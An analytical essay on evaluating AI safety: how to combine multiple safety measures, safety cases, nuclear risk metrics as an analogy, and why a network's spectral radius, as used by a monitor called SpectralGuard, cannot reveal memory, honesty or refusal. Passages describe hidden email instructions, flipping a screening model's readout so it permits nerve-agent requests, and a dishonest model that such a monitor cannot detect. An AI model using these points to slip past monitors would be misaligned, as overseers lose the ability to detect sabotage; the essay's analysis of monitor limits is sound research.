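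In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) profile AI agents with twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They argue that a success rate can't distinguish an agent that always fails at the same tasks from one that fails at random equally often. This difference matters in practice because users can learn to avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails.

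A single measure from the profile can also mislead. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, while one that succeeds 90% of the time gets 0.64, so the consistency score makes sense only alongside the success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three groups into an overall reliability score. They leave safety out of that score and treat any deterioration in it as breaking a hard constraint, because an average could hide rare catastrophes. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. To tell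 these agents apart, a reader has to look at frequency and severity separately, which the profile allows.

### When to compress, and by what rule

Supporters of a single score rightly point out that whoever decides whether to release a model must eventually reduce the profile of measures to a yes or a no. The dispute is therefore over when to combine the results into one answer, and by what rule.

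The table compares two rules on two invented models. One takes an equally weighted average. The other requires a model to meet every threshold.

| Measure | Threshold | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help with weapons | 95 | 99 | 96 |
| Resists hidden instructions | 80 | 98 | 84 |
| Protects private data | 80 | 70 | 83 |
| **Average** | | 89.0 | 87.7 |
| **Lowest score** | | 70 | 83 |
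| **Meets every threshold** | | No | Yes |

Model E has the higher average but fails on private data. Giving private data more than about 40% of the weight would put F ahead, but *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that with any set of positive weights, high scores on other measures can still outweigh a failure on the critical one. For example, if the critical measure has a weight of 40%, a system that gets zero on it and 100 on everything else scores 60, which beats a system that gets 59 on everything. The paper concludes that a score may rank systems that already meet the requirements but shouldn't decide whether they meet them. This seems right for any requirement that people really regard as essential.

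The lowest score is also a scalar, but it doesn't allow compensation. The every-threshold rule can also be turned into a single number by subtracting each threshold from the matching score and taking the smallest result. That gives −10 for E and 1 for F, and a model passes if its number is at least zero. People who favour this rule can therefore accept a single final number, as long as a good score on one hazard can't offset a bad score on another. They would still want to publish the profile, because the number alone doesn't show which hazard needs work.

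Some designs limit how far good results on one measure can offset bad results on another, without ruling this out. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) multiplies an agent's score by the rate at which it respects safety constraints, so an agent that completes its task but ignores every constraint scores zero. But that rate is an average over three kinds of constraint, on tool use, resource access and information flow. If the three are weighted equally, an agent that obeyed the first two perfectly and leaked everything it read would still have a rate of two-thirds.

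*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which is about evidence under the EU's code of practice for AI, offers a worst-case option that takes a model's lowest score on each test item across several conditions. It then averages these minimums, so good results on some items can still offset bad ones on others. The dashboard also lets users decide how much a model's capability should count against it:

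$$\text{score}(w) = s^{\,1-w}\,(100-c)^{w}$$

Here s is the safety score, c is capability and w is the weight the user chooses. A model with s = 90 and c = 60 scores higher than one with s = 60 and c = 20 when w is 0, but lower when w is 0.5, by 60 to 69. If the user chooses w, the measures are combined into one number only when someone has a particular decision to make, which is probably the best time to do it.

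The every-threshold rule gives no credit for exceeding a threshold, and it magnifies noise. If a safe model had a 5% chance of failing each of 17 independent tests by bad luck (Gray Swan's tracker has 17 benchmarks), it would fail at least one 58% of the time. The rule can also be too rigid when hazards do have a common unit, such as deaths. Most people would accept a change to a model that prevented ten deaths from one cause and added one from another, and a rule that rejected it would need a very good justification.

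### Safety cases

A profile lists results but not the reasons they should reassure anyone. Advocates of safety cases want developers to give those reasons. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

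The top claim of a safety case might be that a chatbot will not give meaningful help with biological weapons. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early cases would rely on inability arguments, meaning arguments that the model isn't capable enough to do the harm. The developer would have to justify the capability threshold and show that its tests would have revealed a dangerous ability. Once a model passes the threshold, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards will prevent the harm, and the evidence might then include jailbreak tests. A safety case can accommodate this change more easily than a formula with fixed weights.

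A spectral radius could be part of the evidence in a safety case. The developer of an agent built on Mamba might claim that the agent will remember an instruction not to delete files throughout a 500-token task, and cite logged values of ρ in support. The safety case would then have to justify inferring from a high ρ that the agent will remember that particular instruction, which is the weakest step in the argument for SpectralGuard.

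Safety cases also have weaknesses. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates sixteen kinds of argument separately on how practical they are now, how much confidence they could give and how well they would apply to very powerful systems, and none gets full marks on all three.

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but criticise the way AI researchers and developers use them. Most of the AI cases they discuss are made after the model exists and argue that tests found nothing dangerous. They point out that aerospace engineers make a system safe through decisions during its development, and that a successful test is only one part of the argument. A case written to justify a decision already made can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise. This criticism is fair, and a long document may hide a weak argument better than a short one.

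Even a good safety case leaves some doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses an existing method, Assurance 2.0, to judge how much confidence a case deserves, including when some risks remain, but someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough.

### What a profile costs

The most obvious drawback of using several measures is selective reporting. If two equally safe models differed only by chance on 17 tests, each would win about eight, and each developer could truthfully advertise its wins. Reporting was very uneven before HELM. Liang and colleagues found that earlier work had tested models on an average of only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, and that the original papers on two major models had no dataset in common.

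The remedy is a fixed list of tests that everyone runs in the same way. HELM raised average coverage to 96%, but this took 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of GPU time. The core table alone has up to 2,940 results, far more than a hospital manager can weigh up. A profile of separate measures is even less suitable as an alarm, because an agent can delete a database before anyone has time to study seventeen graphs.

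A long list of measures can also look more complete than it is. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls HELM far ahead of standard practice but finds that it doesn't provide a robust evaluation of models' risks. For example, HELM's measure of sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) came from one set of English film reviews. Testing the model alone may not be enough either. The UK AI Security Institute reports agreement within an international network of evaluators that they should also test AI systems, meaning a model together with whatever surrounds it. It says the best way to do so is still unsettled. Each new combination of model and tools could need its own profile.

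Separate tests can miss failures that arise only when hazards coincide. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) exposed 16 models to four hazards, first separately and then together. In the combined runs, 18.9% of the kinds of failure had not appeared in any of the matching single-hazard runs. However, every model passed more of the combined tests than it would have if the four losses had been independent, so the separate results made the total damage look too large. Adding a combined test to the profile would help, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of hazards.

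People also disagree about thresholds. If the threshold for private data in the table were 70 instead of 80, both models would pass. Choosing that threshold is as much a value judgement as choosing a weight, though probably easier to debate. Privacy experts can discuss how much leakage is tolerable without deciding how many leaks are as bad as one weapon recipe.

### Core damage frequency

Nuclear regulators have long used a single safety number, core damage frequency, alongside other requirements. It is the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year. At a frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have about one such accident a century on average.

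The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this number when a plant's operator wants to change something that the plant's licence covers. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) sets out three ranges:

- If the change would add less than one in a million per reactor-year, the NRC will consider it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total. (If there are signs that the total is well above one in 10,000, the focus should be on reducing it.)
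- If it would add between one in a million and one in 100,000, the NRC will consider it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below one in 10,000.
- If it would add more than one in 100,000, the NRC would not normally consider it.

Two plants can have the same core damage frequency even if one would contain the radioactive material after an accident and the other would release it. The NRC therefore sets a second group of limits, each ten times lower than the matching limit on core damage, on the frequency of large releases that happen before emergency measures can protect the public.

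These limits address only one of five principles. A change should also comply with existing regulations, keep enough safety margin, preserve defence in depth and be monitored afterwards. The guidance states that no single analysis is "sufficient in and of itself". It also states that an operator proposing several changes together shouldn't offset a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a burst tube in a steam generator, with a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes.

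Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, from a robust design to containment and evacuation plans. The NRC values it partly because it protects against failures that are missing from the calculation because nobody foresaw them. For example, a plant whose one barrier fails once in 100,000 demands has the same calculated probability of failure as a plant whose two independent barriers fail once in 100 and once in 1,000. If engineers have overlooked a fault that disables one barrier, the first plant has no protection left, while the second still has a barrier that works at least 99% of the time.

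AI developers have begun to adopt the same approach. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says they combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, but that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts can still get past safeguards about half the time. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 edition recommends layering several approaches to managing risk. The benefit depends on the layers failing independently. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if the same attacks defeat both.

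### Why the nuclear number is easier to defend

Core damage frequency has a unit that people can interpret, so frequencies from different causes can be added. If fires are expected to cause two core damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years and floods three, the total is five. The NRC warns that some estimates are deliberately more pessimistic than others, so the total needs careful interpretation, but it is still meaningful. Nobody knows how to add a spectral radius of 0.9 to a 95% refusal rate, or how to convert either into expected injuries per million conversations.

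The core damage frequency also comes from a model of how accidents happen. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a loss of power, and trace which combinations of pump failures, valve failures and human errors would lead to core damage. Much of the data comes from decades of operating and maintenance records. If the calculated frequency seems wrong, an engineer can look for the faulty assumption. SpectralGuard models how memory fades, but not how a faded memory leads to harm or how often people would encounter it.

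Even so, some experts reject core damage frequency. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that it is biased towards optimism and that regulators should stop using it. The usual calculation multiplies λ, the rate of events that could start an accident, by p, the share of those events that get past the plant's protections:

$$\text{CDF} = p\,\lambda$$

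Analysts usually estimate p as the fraction of time that protections are down. This estimate is too low if dangerous events tend to arrive when protections are weak. Suppose one such event arrives every ten years and protections are down 0.1% of the time. The calculated frequency of core damage is then one in 10,000 per reactor-year, but if protections are down during 1% of these events, the true frequency is one in 1,000. Wortman and colleagues add that a reactor will suffer core damage at most once, so nobody can check its predicted frequency by direct observation.

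This is a serious objection to treating the number as an accurate forecast, but a less convincing reason to abandon it. Analysts do try to allow for known causes that disable several protections at once, and an estimate that is too low can still show which of two designs is riskier if the bias is similar in both. The possible bias is also a good reason to require defence in depth, as the NRC already does.

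The requirements without numbers are harder to enforce. When the NRC revised its guidance on defence in depth, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, complained in its comments that the new criteria might be too prescriptive. A rule proposed in July 2026 raises the opposite worry, that the guidance is too vague. It would let operators approve some changes themselves if the increase in core damage frequency is below one in two million per reactor-year and they maintain defence in depth and safety margins. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) supports the proposal but notes that the guidance is detailed about the frequencies and gives little help with the other two conditions, even though judging them takes "significant qualitative judgment". An operator in a hurry might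 concentrate on the condition that is easiest to calculate.

The committee also suggests a separate assessment for new types of reactor. Many existing rules come from experience with large water-cooled reactors, so a very different design might comply with them and still lack enough defence in depth. Language models have much less operating experience behind them than these reactors, and a developer may replace a model before anyone has learned how often it fails.

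## Whether networks with the same spectral radius behave alike

The four views differ partly on the factual question of whether two networks with the same number behave alike. The earlier examples of the matrix M and the zero matrix show that networks with the same spectral radius can behave differently. A few more small examples show how much else the spectral radius can miss.

### Growth before decay

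The matrices A and B both have a spectral radius of 0.9:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

B shrinks every vector by 10% at each step. A, which is Buehlmaier's earlier example with a 10 in place of the 5, also shrinks every vector in the long run, but its powers are

$$A^k = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9^k & 10k \cdot 0.9^{k-1} \\ 0 & 0.9^k \end{pmatrix}$$

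The top-right entry peaks at 38.7 at steps 9 and 10. A disturbance along the second coordinate therefore grows about 39-fold, and it doesn't drop below its starting size until step 63. Under B, the same disturbance would have shrunk to about 0.1% of its starting size by then.

In a real network, the later decay may never happen. The matrix only approximates the network near its current state, and a disturbance that has grown 39-fold can push the network well outside the region where the approximation holds. Temporary growth can also be useful. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) describes a recurrent network designed to allow temporary growth, which lets it represent a wider range of patterns.

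Buehlmaier proves that the Jacobian of a looped transformer has a similar triangular shape if each token can read only itself and earlier tokens. The diagonal blocks describe how each token's state affects itself, and the blocks below them describe how earlier tokens affect later ones. The eigenvalues depend only on the diagonal blocks, so at a given state, one token could influence another weakly or overwhelmingly without changing ρ. (Attention can still change ρ indirectly, by moving the state at which one takes the Jacobian.) Leaving out this influence between tokens is a serious omission for safety, because a malicious instruction hidden in an email works by influencing the tokens after it.

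The Kreiss constant, 𝒦, measures the potential for temporary growth. By one of its definitions, it is the furthest that a small change to the matrix can push an eigenvalue beyond 1, relative to the size of the change:

$$\mathcal{K}(A) = \sup_{\varepsilon > 0} \frac{\rho_\varepsilon(A) - 1}{\varepsilon}$$

Here ρ_ε(A) is the largest spectral radius that A can have after a change with a spectral norm of at most ε. For example, replacing the bottom-left zero of A with 0.004 moves its eigenvalues to 0.7 and 1.1. The larger one exceeds 1 by 0.1, and 0.1/0.004 = 25, which is A's Kreiss constant to the nearest whole number. The spectral radius of A is fragile, because changing one entry by just over 0.001 makes the matrix unstable.

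Mitchell (2019), in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, gives the theorem that links 𝒦 to growth. For an n-by-n matrix,

$$\mathcal{K}(A) \le \sup_{k \ge 0} \|A^k\| \le e\,n\,\mathcal{K}(A)$$

For A, this puts the peak between 25 and 136, and the true value is 38.7. B has a Kreiss constant of 1, as does every diagonal or symmetric matrix with a spectral radius of at most 1. For a state with 1,000 coordinates, the upper limit is more than 2,700 times the lower one, so 𝒦 gives only a rough idea of the peak.

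𝒦 also takes a lot of computation. Mitchell devised the first algorithms that are guaranteed to find it. The computation they need grows with n⁶, or with n⁴ on average in the faster versions, compared with n³ for finding the eigenvalues. At n = 1,000, even a faster version takes roughly 1,000 times as much computation as finding the eigenvalues. A faster search without the guarantee can stop at a local maximum and return too low a value, which would make the network look more stable than it is.

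𝒦 isn't needed when the number of steps is known. For a looped model that makes eight passes, one can multiply the Jacobians of those passes and take the spectral norm of the product. This gives the most a very small disturbance can grow over the eight passes, but only for one input, so the calculation must be repeated for each input.

### Matrices that change

The spectral radius can also mislead badly when the matrix changes from step to step. Compare the matrix M used earlier with its mirror image N:

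$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

M and N both have a spectral radius of 0, but their product MN has a spectral radius of 4. If a network alternates between M and N, a disturbance can double at every step and reach 1,024 times its original size after ten. A monitor that logged the spectral radius at each step would record 0 every time.

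The joint spectral radius covers this case, because it allows for every order of the matrices. *Computationally efficient approximations of the joint spectral radius* credits the idea to Rota and Strang in the early 1960s. For a set of matrices Σ, the formula is

$$\rho(\Sigma) = \lim_{k \to \infty} \; \max_{M_1, \dots, M_k \in \Sigma} \|M_k \cdots M_1\|^{1/k}$$

For M and N it is 2, because neither matrix can more than double a vector, and alternating them can double one every time.

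*On the Finiteness Property for Rational Matrices* describes a way to approximate the joint spectral radius. Among all products of length k, the kth root of the largest spectral radius gives a lower limit, and the kth root of the largest norm gives an upper limit. For M and N, the single matrices give limits of 0 and 2, and products of two raise the lower limit to 2, so the joint spectral radius is 2. Other sets may need much longer products, and ten matrices have ten billion products of length ten. No algorithm can approximate the joint spectral radius to a guaranteed accuracy in polynomial time unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

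No program can correctly determine, for every set of matrices, whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1, as *It is undecidable whether the growth rate of a given bilinear system* (2022) notes. If the true value is exactly 1, the upper and lower bounds can keep getting closer to it forever without ruling out a value slightly above 1. In practice, this matters less than the amount of computation needed, because a developer can insist on a value clearly below 1.

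In *The Joint Spectral Radius of Neural Networks* (2025), Deidda, Guglielmi and Tudisco extend the joint spectral radius to nonlinear networks. They replace the matrices with the functions that layers compute, and the norm with the size of the largest output that an input of size at most 1 can produce. They prove that every sequence of layers shrinks every input towards zero at an exponential rate if and only if the resulting radius is below 1. They also state that if the radius is above 1, at least one sequence of layers makes some input grow without limit.

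The theory assumes that multiplying the input by a factor above one never multiplies the output by more than that factor, and that raising an input never lowers an output. A layer satisfies both conditions if its weights and biases are all non-negative and it uses a common activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Language models have many negative weights, which let evidence count against an answer, so the theory doesn't cover them.

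A version based on Jacobians might give sharper results about small disturbances, but it is harder to analyse. Deidda and colleagues point out that even a finite set of layers has infinitely many Jacobians, since each depends on the input. Not every sequence of Jacobians can occur, because each layer's Jacobian is evaluated at the previous layer's output.

The joint spectral radius is also needlessly pessimistic for a trained network. It allows for every order of layers and unlimited depth, but a trained network has a finite number of layers in a fixed order. For one input, the norm of the product of the layers' Jacobians is more informative and much easier to compute. A guarantee for all inputs requires a Lipschitz bound, which is usually loose.

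### Lost dimensions

Suppose two state space models each have a 16-dimensional state and a diagonal transition matrix. All sixteen diagonal entries are 0.98 in the first model, while the second has one entry of 0.98 and fifteen of 0.10. Both have a spectral radius of 0.98 and therefore the same half-life, 34 tokens. If each model stores a different number in each coordinate, then after ten tokens the first retains 82% of every number, while the second retains 82% of one number and a ten-billionth of each of the others.

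The difference can be large in practice. Guragain, Kakalis and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *The Whale That Outswam Evolution*, studied echo-state networks, in which the recurrent weights stay fixed and training adjusts only a linear readout. They took the wiring of six animal nervous systems and brains and set every network's spectral radius to 0.97. They then measured memory capacity, which is how well a readout can reconstruct the input from one step ago, two steps ago and so on up to 50, with at most one point for each delay. Finally, they used search algorithms to adjust the strengths of the existing connections, rescaling the networks to 0.97 as they went. The best algorithm gave these results:

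| Wiring | Units | Memory capacity, original weights | Memory capacity, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 279 | 1.39 | 23.91 |
| Macaque | 29 | 4.75 | 15.47 |
| Human | 83 | 2.00 | 16.48 |

With the roundworm's wiring, memory capacity rose 17-fold while the spectral radius stayed the same. Even with the original weights, the macaque network had more than three times the memory capacity of the roundworm network, with about a tenth as many units. The original weights are all non-negative, and such matrices often have one large eigenvalue and many much smaller ones. This may be why the original networks had such low memory capacity.

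Adding the average size of the eigenvalues to the spectral radius takes little extra computation. This average is 0.98 for the first 16-dimensional model and 0.155 for the second. Vilimelis Aceituno, Yan and Liu (2017), in *Tailoring Recurrent Neural Networks for Optimal Learning*, found that it tracked memory capacity in random echo-state networks, including networks with the same spectral radius. For a diagonal matrix, it is the average size of the diagonal entries, while a full matrix requires computing all the eigenvalues and not just the largest. A higher average isn't always better. Their networks did best at 0.55 to 0.6 when forecasting one chaotic series, at 0.3 to 0.4 when forecasting the intensity of a laser and at 0.6 to 0.7 when recognising spoken digits.

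The average can also overstate memory. If the first model writes the same signal into all sixteen coordinates, they all fade at the same rate and hold sixteen copies of one number. Counting distinct memories also requires knowing how inputs enter the state. The controllability Gramian in Bonetto's memory bound contains this information for a fixed transition matrix, but the bound uses only the Gramian's largest eigenvalue, which doesn't show how many distinct memories there are.

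Networks can also do the same job with different eigenvalues. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes trained examples, so unusual eigenvalues alone are not evidence of a fault.

### The output layer

Even a complete description of a network's memory leaves out what the network does with it. A state space model's output y depends on its state h through a readout matrix C:

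$$y = Ch$$

Suppose a small model screens requests to a chatbot, blocking a request if y is positive and allowing it if y is negative. Replacing C with −C in the final layer reverses every decision, so the model now blocks requests for recipes and allows requests for help making nerve agents. The transition matrices are unchanged, and so are their spectral radius, Kreiss constant and joint spectral radius.

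Reversing every output of a language model would produce nonsense, because the model would favour the least likely words. A more realistic change is to swap the output weights for "yes" and "no". If the answer is a single word, the values of ρ logged up to that point will be identical for the honest model and the dishonest one. In a longer answer, the model's earlier words become part of its input, so later values could differ, but there is no reason to expect a lie to lower ρ.

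Echo-state networks with the same spectral radius can also behave differently without any sabotage. Guragain and colleagues could train their networks, with the original weights, for four different tasks, including recalling past inputs and predicting chaotic series, by changing only the readout, which leaves the spectral radius of the recurrent weights unchanged.

The example therefore proves that the recurrent spectral radius ρ can't determine a model's honesty, refusal or goals, since two models can have the same ρ and give opposite answers. These properties probably depend on weights throughout a real model, but no other number computed from the transition matrices would determine them either. The alternative is to test the model's behaviour, which takes more work and can miss rare failures.

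### How the architecture matters

Mamba's design rules out temporary growth within a layer. Its state matrix is diagonal, and a diagonal matrix never stretches a vector by more than its spectral radius. Because that radius is at most 1, a disturbance to the state can't grow at any token, even though the matrix changes at each one. A disturbance can still grow as it passes between layers, where Mamba uses full weight matrices and nonlinear functions. Lost dimensions and the output layer remain problems.

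Mamba's memory can also fade much faster than one would estimate from ρ. Each channel, a separate part of a layer's state, has its own step size. Suppose that one channel keeps 90% of its contents at odd tokens and 10% at even ones, while another does the reverse. The layer's spectral radius is then 0.9 at every token, and multiplying these radii over ten tokens gives an estimate of 35% remaining. But each channel keeps only 9% over every two tokens, so about six millionths remain after ten. A monitor can avoid this mistake by multiplying the factors for each coordinate separately and then taking the largest product. This requires only one running product per coordinate.

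In some other recurrent models, ρ is useless as an alarm because it never changes. One is DeltaNet, whose transition matrices, unlike Mamba's, mix the coordinates (*DeltaProduct*, 2025). A DeltaNet matrix has the eigenvalue 1 in every direction but one, according to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026). In the remaining direction the eigenvalue is 1 − β, where the model computes β from the current token. As long as 1 − β stays between −1 and 1, the spectral radius is exactly 1. Yet a token with β = 1 erases one direction of the state. Sixteen such tokens, each erasing a direction at right angles to the others, would wipe a 16-dimensional memory even though each token's matrix has ρ = 1.

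DeltaNet's state can't explode under repeated multiplication, because the norm of each matrix is also at most 1, as *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) notes. The sign of the remaining eigenvalue also matters, but the spectral radius doesn't depend on it. A negative eigenvalue lets the model flip a stored value back and forth to track whether something has happened an odd or even number of times.

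An ordinary feedforward network or transformer applies a different map at each layer, so all of these problems can arise. In a feedforward network, the spectral radius of a weight matrix may not reflect what the network does. Suppose M connects two layers of two neurons each. Swapping the two neurons in the later layer, along with their biases and onward connections, doesn't change the network's outputs. But it swaps the rows of M, which raises the spectral radius from 0 to 2 while the spectral norm stays at 2. In a recurrent network, the same neurons are at both ends of the matrix, so relabelling them reorders rows and columns together and leaves the spectral radius unchanged.

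Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, tested whether eigenvalues can predict failed training runs in transformers. Before training, they fitted a separate matrix to each layer's effect on a sample of inputs. They then recorded its spectral radius and the share of its eigenvalues with a size between 0.90 and 1.05. The results for four designs, which differ in how they normalise (rescale) activations, include:

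| Normalisation | Average ρ | Share of eigenvalues near 1 | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.80 | 96.4% |
| Pre-LN | 2.29 | 0.16 | 0% |
| DeepNorm | 3.94 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Post-LN | 7.48 | 0.66 | 0% |

Training failed for only one of the four designs, the one with the lowest spectral radius. Someone who assumed that a lower spectral radius means a more stable network would therefore have chosen the worst design.

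The share of eigenvalues near 1 predicted failure much better than ρ did. Kim and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.995 for the share and 0.845 for ρ, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. But 81 of the 84 runs without normalisation failed, and none of the 130 runs with it did. Checking only whether a network normalises its activations would therefore give an AUROC of 0.989, so the eigenvalues may add little information.

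### Where the spectral radius is enough

Despite these examples, the spectral radius is still reliable in the setting it comes from, where a system applies one fixed matrix over and over. There, every disturbance dies out when ρ is below 1, and at least one doesn't when ρ is 1 or more, whatever the matrix's other properties. A and B differ enormously at step 10, but both eventually settle, as ρ predicts. ρ takes no account of the readout, but the readout doesn't affect whether disturbances die out.

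The same rule works for small disturbances around a fixed point of a nonlinear loop, except that ρ = 1 does not determine whether the fixed point is stable. Buehlmaier examined 285 random looped transformers that had settled, with states of up to 256 coordinates. The Jacobian's spectral radius was below 1 in every case, which correctly identified them all as stable against small disturbances. A test based on the spectral norm would have certified none of them, because the norm was always above 1.

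Developers can also use the spectral radius to improve looped models, which often do worse if they make more passes than they did in training. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* tests a penalty on the spectral radius in Ouro, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, Ouro's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 70.5% with four passes and 53.0% with eight. With the penalty and a varying number of passes during training, it was 74.2% with four and 65.6% with eight. Both changes helped slow the decline.

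The penalty adds little computation because the method only estimates ρ. It applies the Jacobian to a random vector, rescales the result to length 1, applies the Jacobian again and measures the stretch. The estimate is crude, and for the matrix A, starting from the second coordinate, it gives 1.79, about twice the true value of 0.9. The error may be helpful, since a penalty on this estimate also discourages temporary growth.

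A stable loop can still settle on a wrong answer. Buehlmaier trained a small looped transformer to copy a symbol across several positions in eight passes. Training made the settled state more stable, lowering its spectral radius from about 0.84 to 0.72. But the model answered correctly only if it was stopped within a few passes of the eighth, and by the time it settled, its answer was wrong. The spectral radius correctly indicated that the loop would settle, but it would not have helped anyone decide when to stop.

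## Whether internal numbers predict how a network behaves

To find out how often networks with the same number behave differently, one has to compute the number for many networks and compare it with what they do. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for generalisation, which is how well a network handles examples it was not trained on. Generalisation is a good test case because it is much easier to measure than safety.

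### Generalisation measures

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large comparison. They wanted to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error rate on new images and on its training images. They picked three settings for each of seven features of a network and its training, such as depth, width and learning rate, and trained one network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 (3⁷) combinations. They stopped every run at about the same training loss, because differences in loss would otherwise have predicted much of the gap.

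They then computed about 40 measures for each network. Their main statistic, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the right order minus the share that it puts in the wrong order. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. These are some of the results, with τ also converted into the share of pairs in the right order:

| Measure | What it reflects | τ | Pairs in the right order |
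|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | How easily changes in proportion to each weight's size raise the training error | 0.484 | 74% |
| Sharpness bound | The same for changes that ignore the weights' sizes | 0.400 | 70% |
| Path norm | The combined strength of all paths from input to output | 0.373 | 69% |
| Parameter norm | The overall size of the weights | 0.073 | 54% |
| Spectral bound | Mainly the product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 | 23% |

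The spectral bound uses the same product as the loose Lipschitz bounds described earlier. In theory, a smaller product should mean a smaller generalisation gap, but in 77% of pairs the network with the smaller value had the larger gap. When only depth changed, τ was −0.908. A bound can be correct and still rank networks badly if it is far above the true gap for all of them. Reversing the ranking would give a better predictor than sharpness, but the theory behind the measure would not support it, and nobody would know when it might fail.

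A trivial measure can also get a fairly high τ. Jiang and colleagues calculated that ranking networks by depth alone, with ties broken at random, would give a τ of 0.362, almost as high as the path norm's. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one feature and averaged the results over all seven features. The depth-only measure's score fell to 0.11, while magnitude-aware sharpness scored 0.516.

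Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected that even a careful average can hide complete failures (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). They tested 24 of these measures on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Each test compared two designs that differed in one respect, such as having two layers or three. They trained ten networks of each design from different random starts, which gave 100 pairs per test and about 1.6 million rankings in total.

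Each of the 24 measures was judged by its worst test, and every one had at least one test in which it got the direction wrong for all the pairs. A measure based on flatness and the size of the weights did well when depth rose from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but most people already know that more data helps.

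Judging a measure by its worst result is severe, and a measure that fails in a few odd cases could still be good enough for a first look at many similar networks. For safety, the severity seems right to me only when the number will be applied to new designs, since the user can't tell in advance whether a new design is one of the odd cases. *Position* (2025)

 argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile, so five more years of work had not settled the matter.

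### Sharpness

Sharpness did best in the first comparison. It measures how fast the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and a common version is the spectral radius of the Hessian. The idea is that a network in a wide, flat valley of the loss depends less on the details of its training data.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that anyone can raise this number as far as they like without changing what the network does. In a network with ReLU activations, multiplying the weights into a layer by a positive number α multiplies the layer's outputs by α, and dividing the next layer's weights by α cancels the effect. The network computes the same function, but its Hessian H becomes

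$$H' = D H D, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha^{-1} I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha I \end{pmatrix}$$

A large Hessian eigenvalue does not prove that a network will generalise badly, as a network with two weights shows. Suppose the network outputs θ₂ · max(0, θ₁x) and is trained on one example, where the input and target are both 1 and the loss is half the squared error. Any two positive weights whose product is 1 fit the example perfectly, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is then θ₁² + θ₂². This is 2 for weights of 1 and 1, and 100.01 for weights of 10 and 0.1, although the two networks give the same output for every input.

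The proof matters less for networks that nobody has rescaled. At a learning rate of 0.1, the stability limit of 2/η described earlier is 20, so ordinary gradient descent could settle at weights of 1 and 1 but not at 10 and 0.1. This may partly explain why sharpness is informative among networks trained in similar ways. Magnitude-aware sharpness also largely avoids the rescaling problem, because it changes each weight in proportion to its size. It had the higher τ of the two versions in the table.

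Even so, flatness may not be what makes these networks generalise. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three situations in two-layer ReLU networks, depending on the data and the architecture. In the first, flatness provably guarantees good generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and so do networks trained for flatness. In the third, some of the flattest networks still generalise badly, but networks trained for flatness generalise well, so something else must be helping.

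### Reading danger from activations

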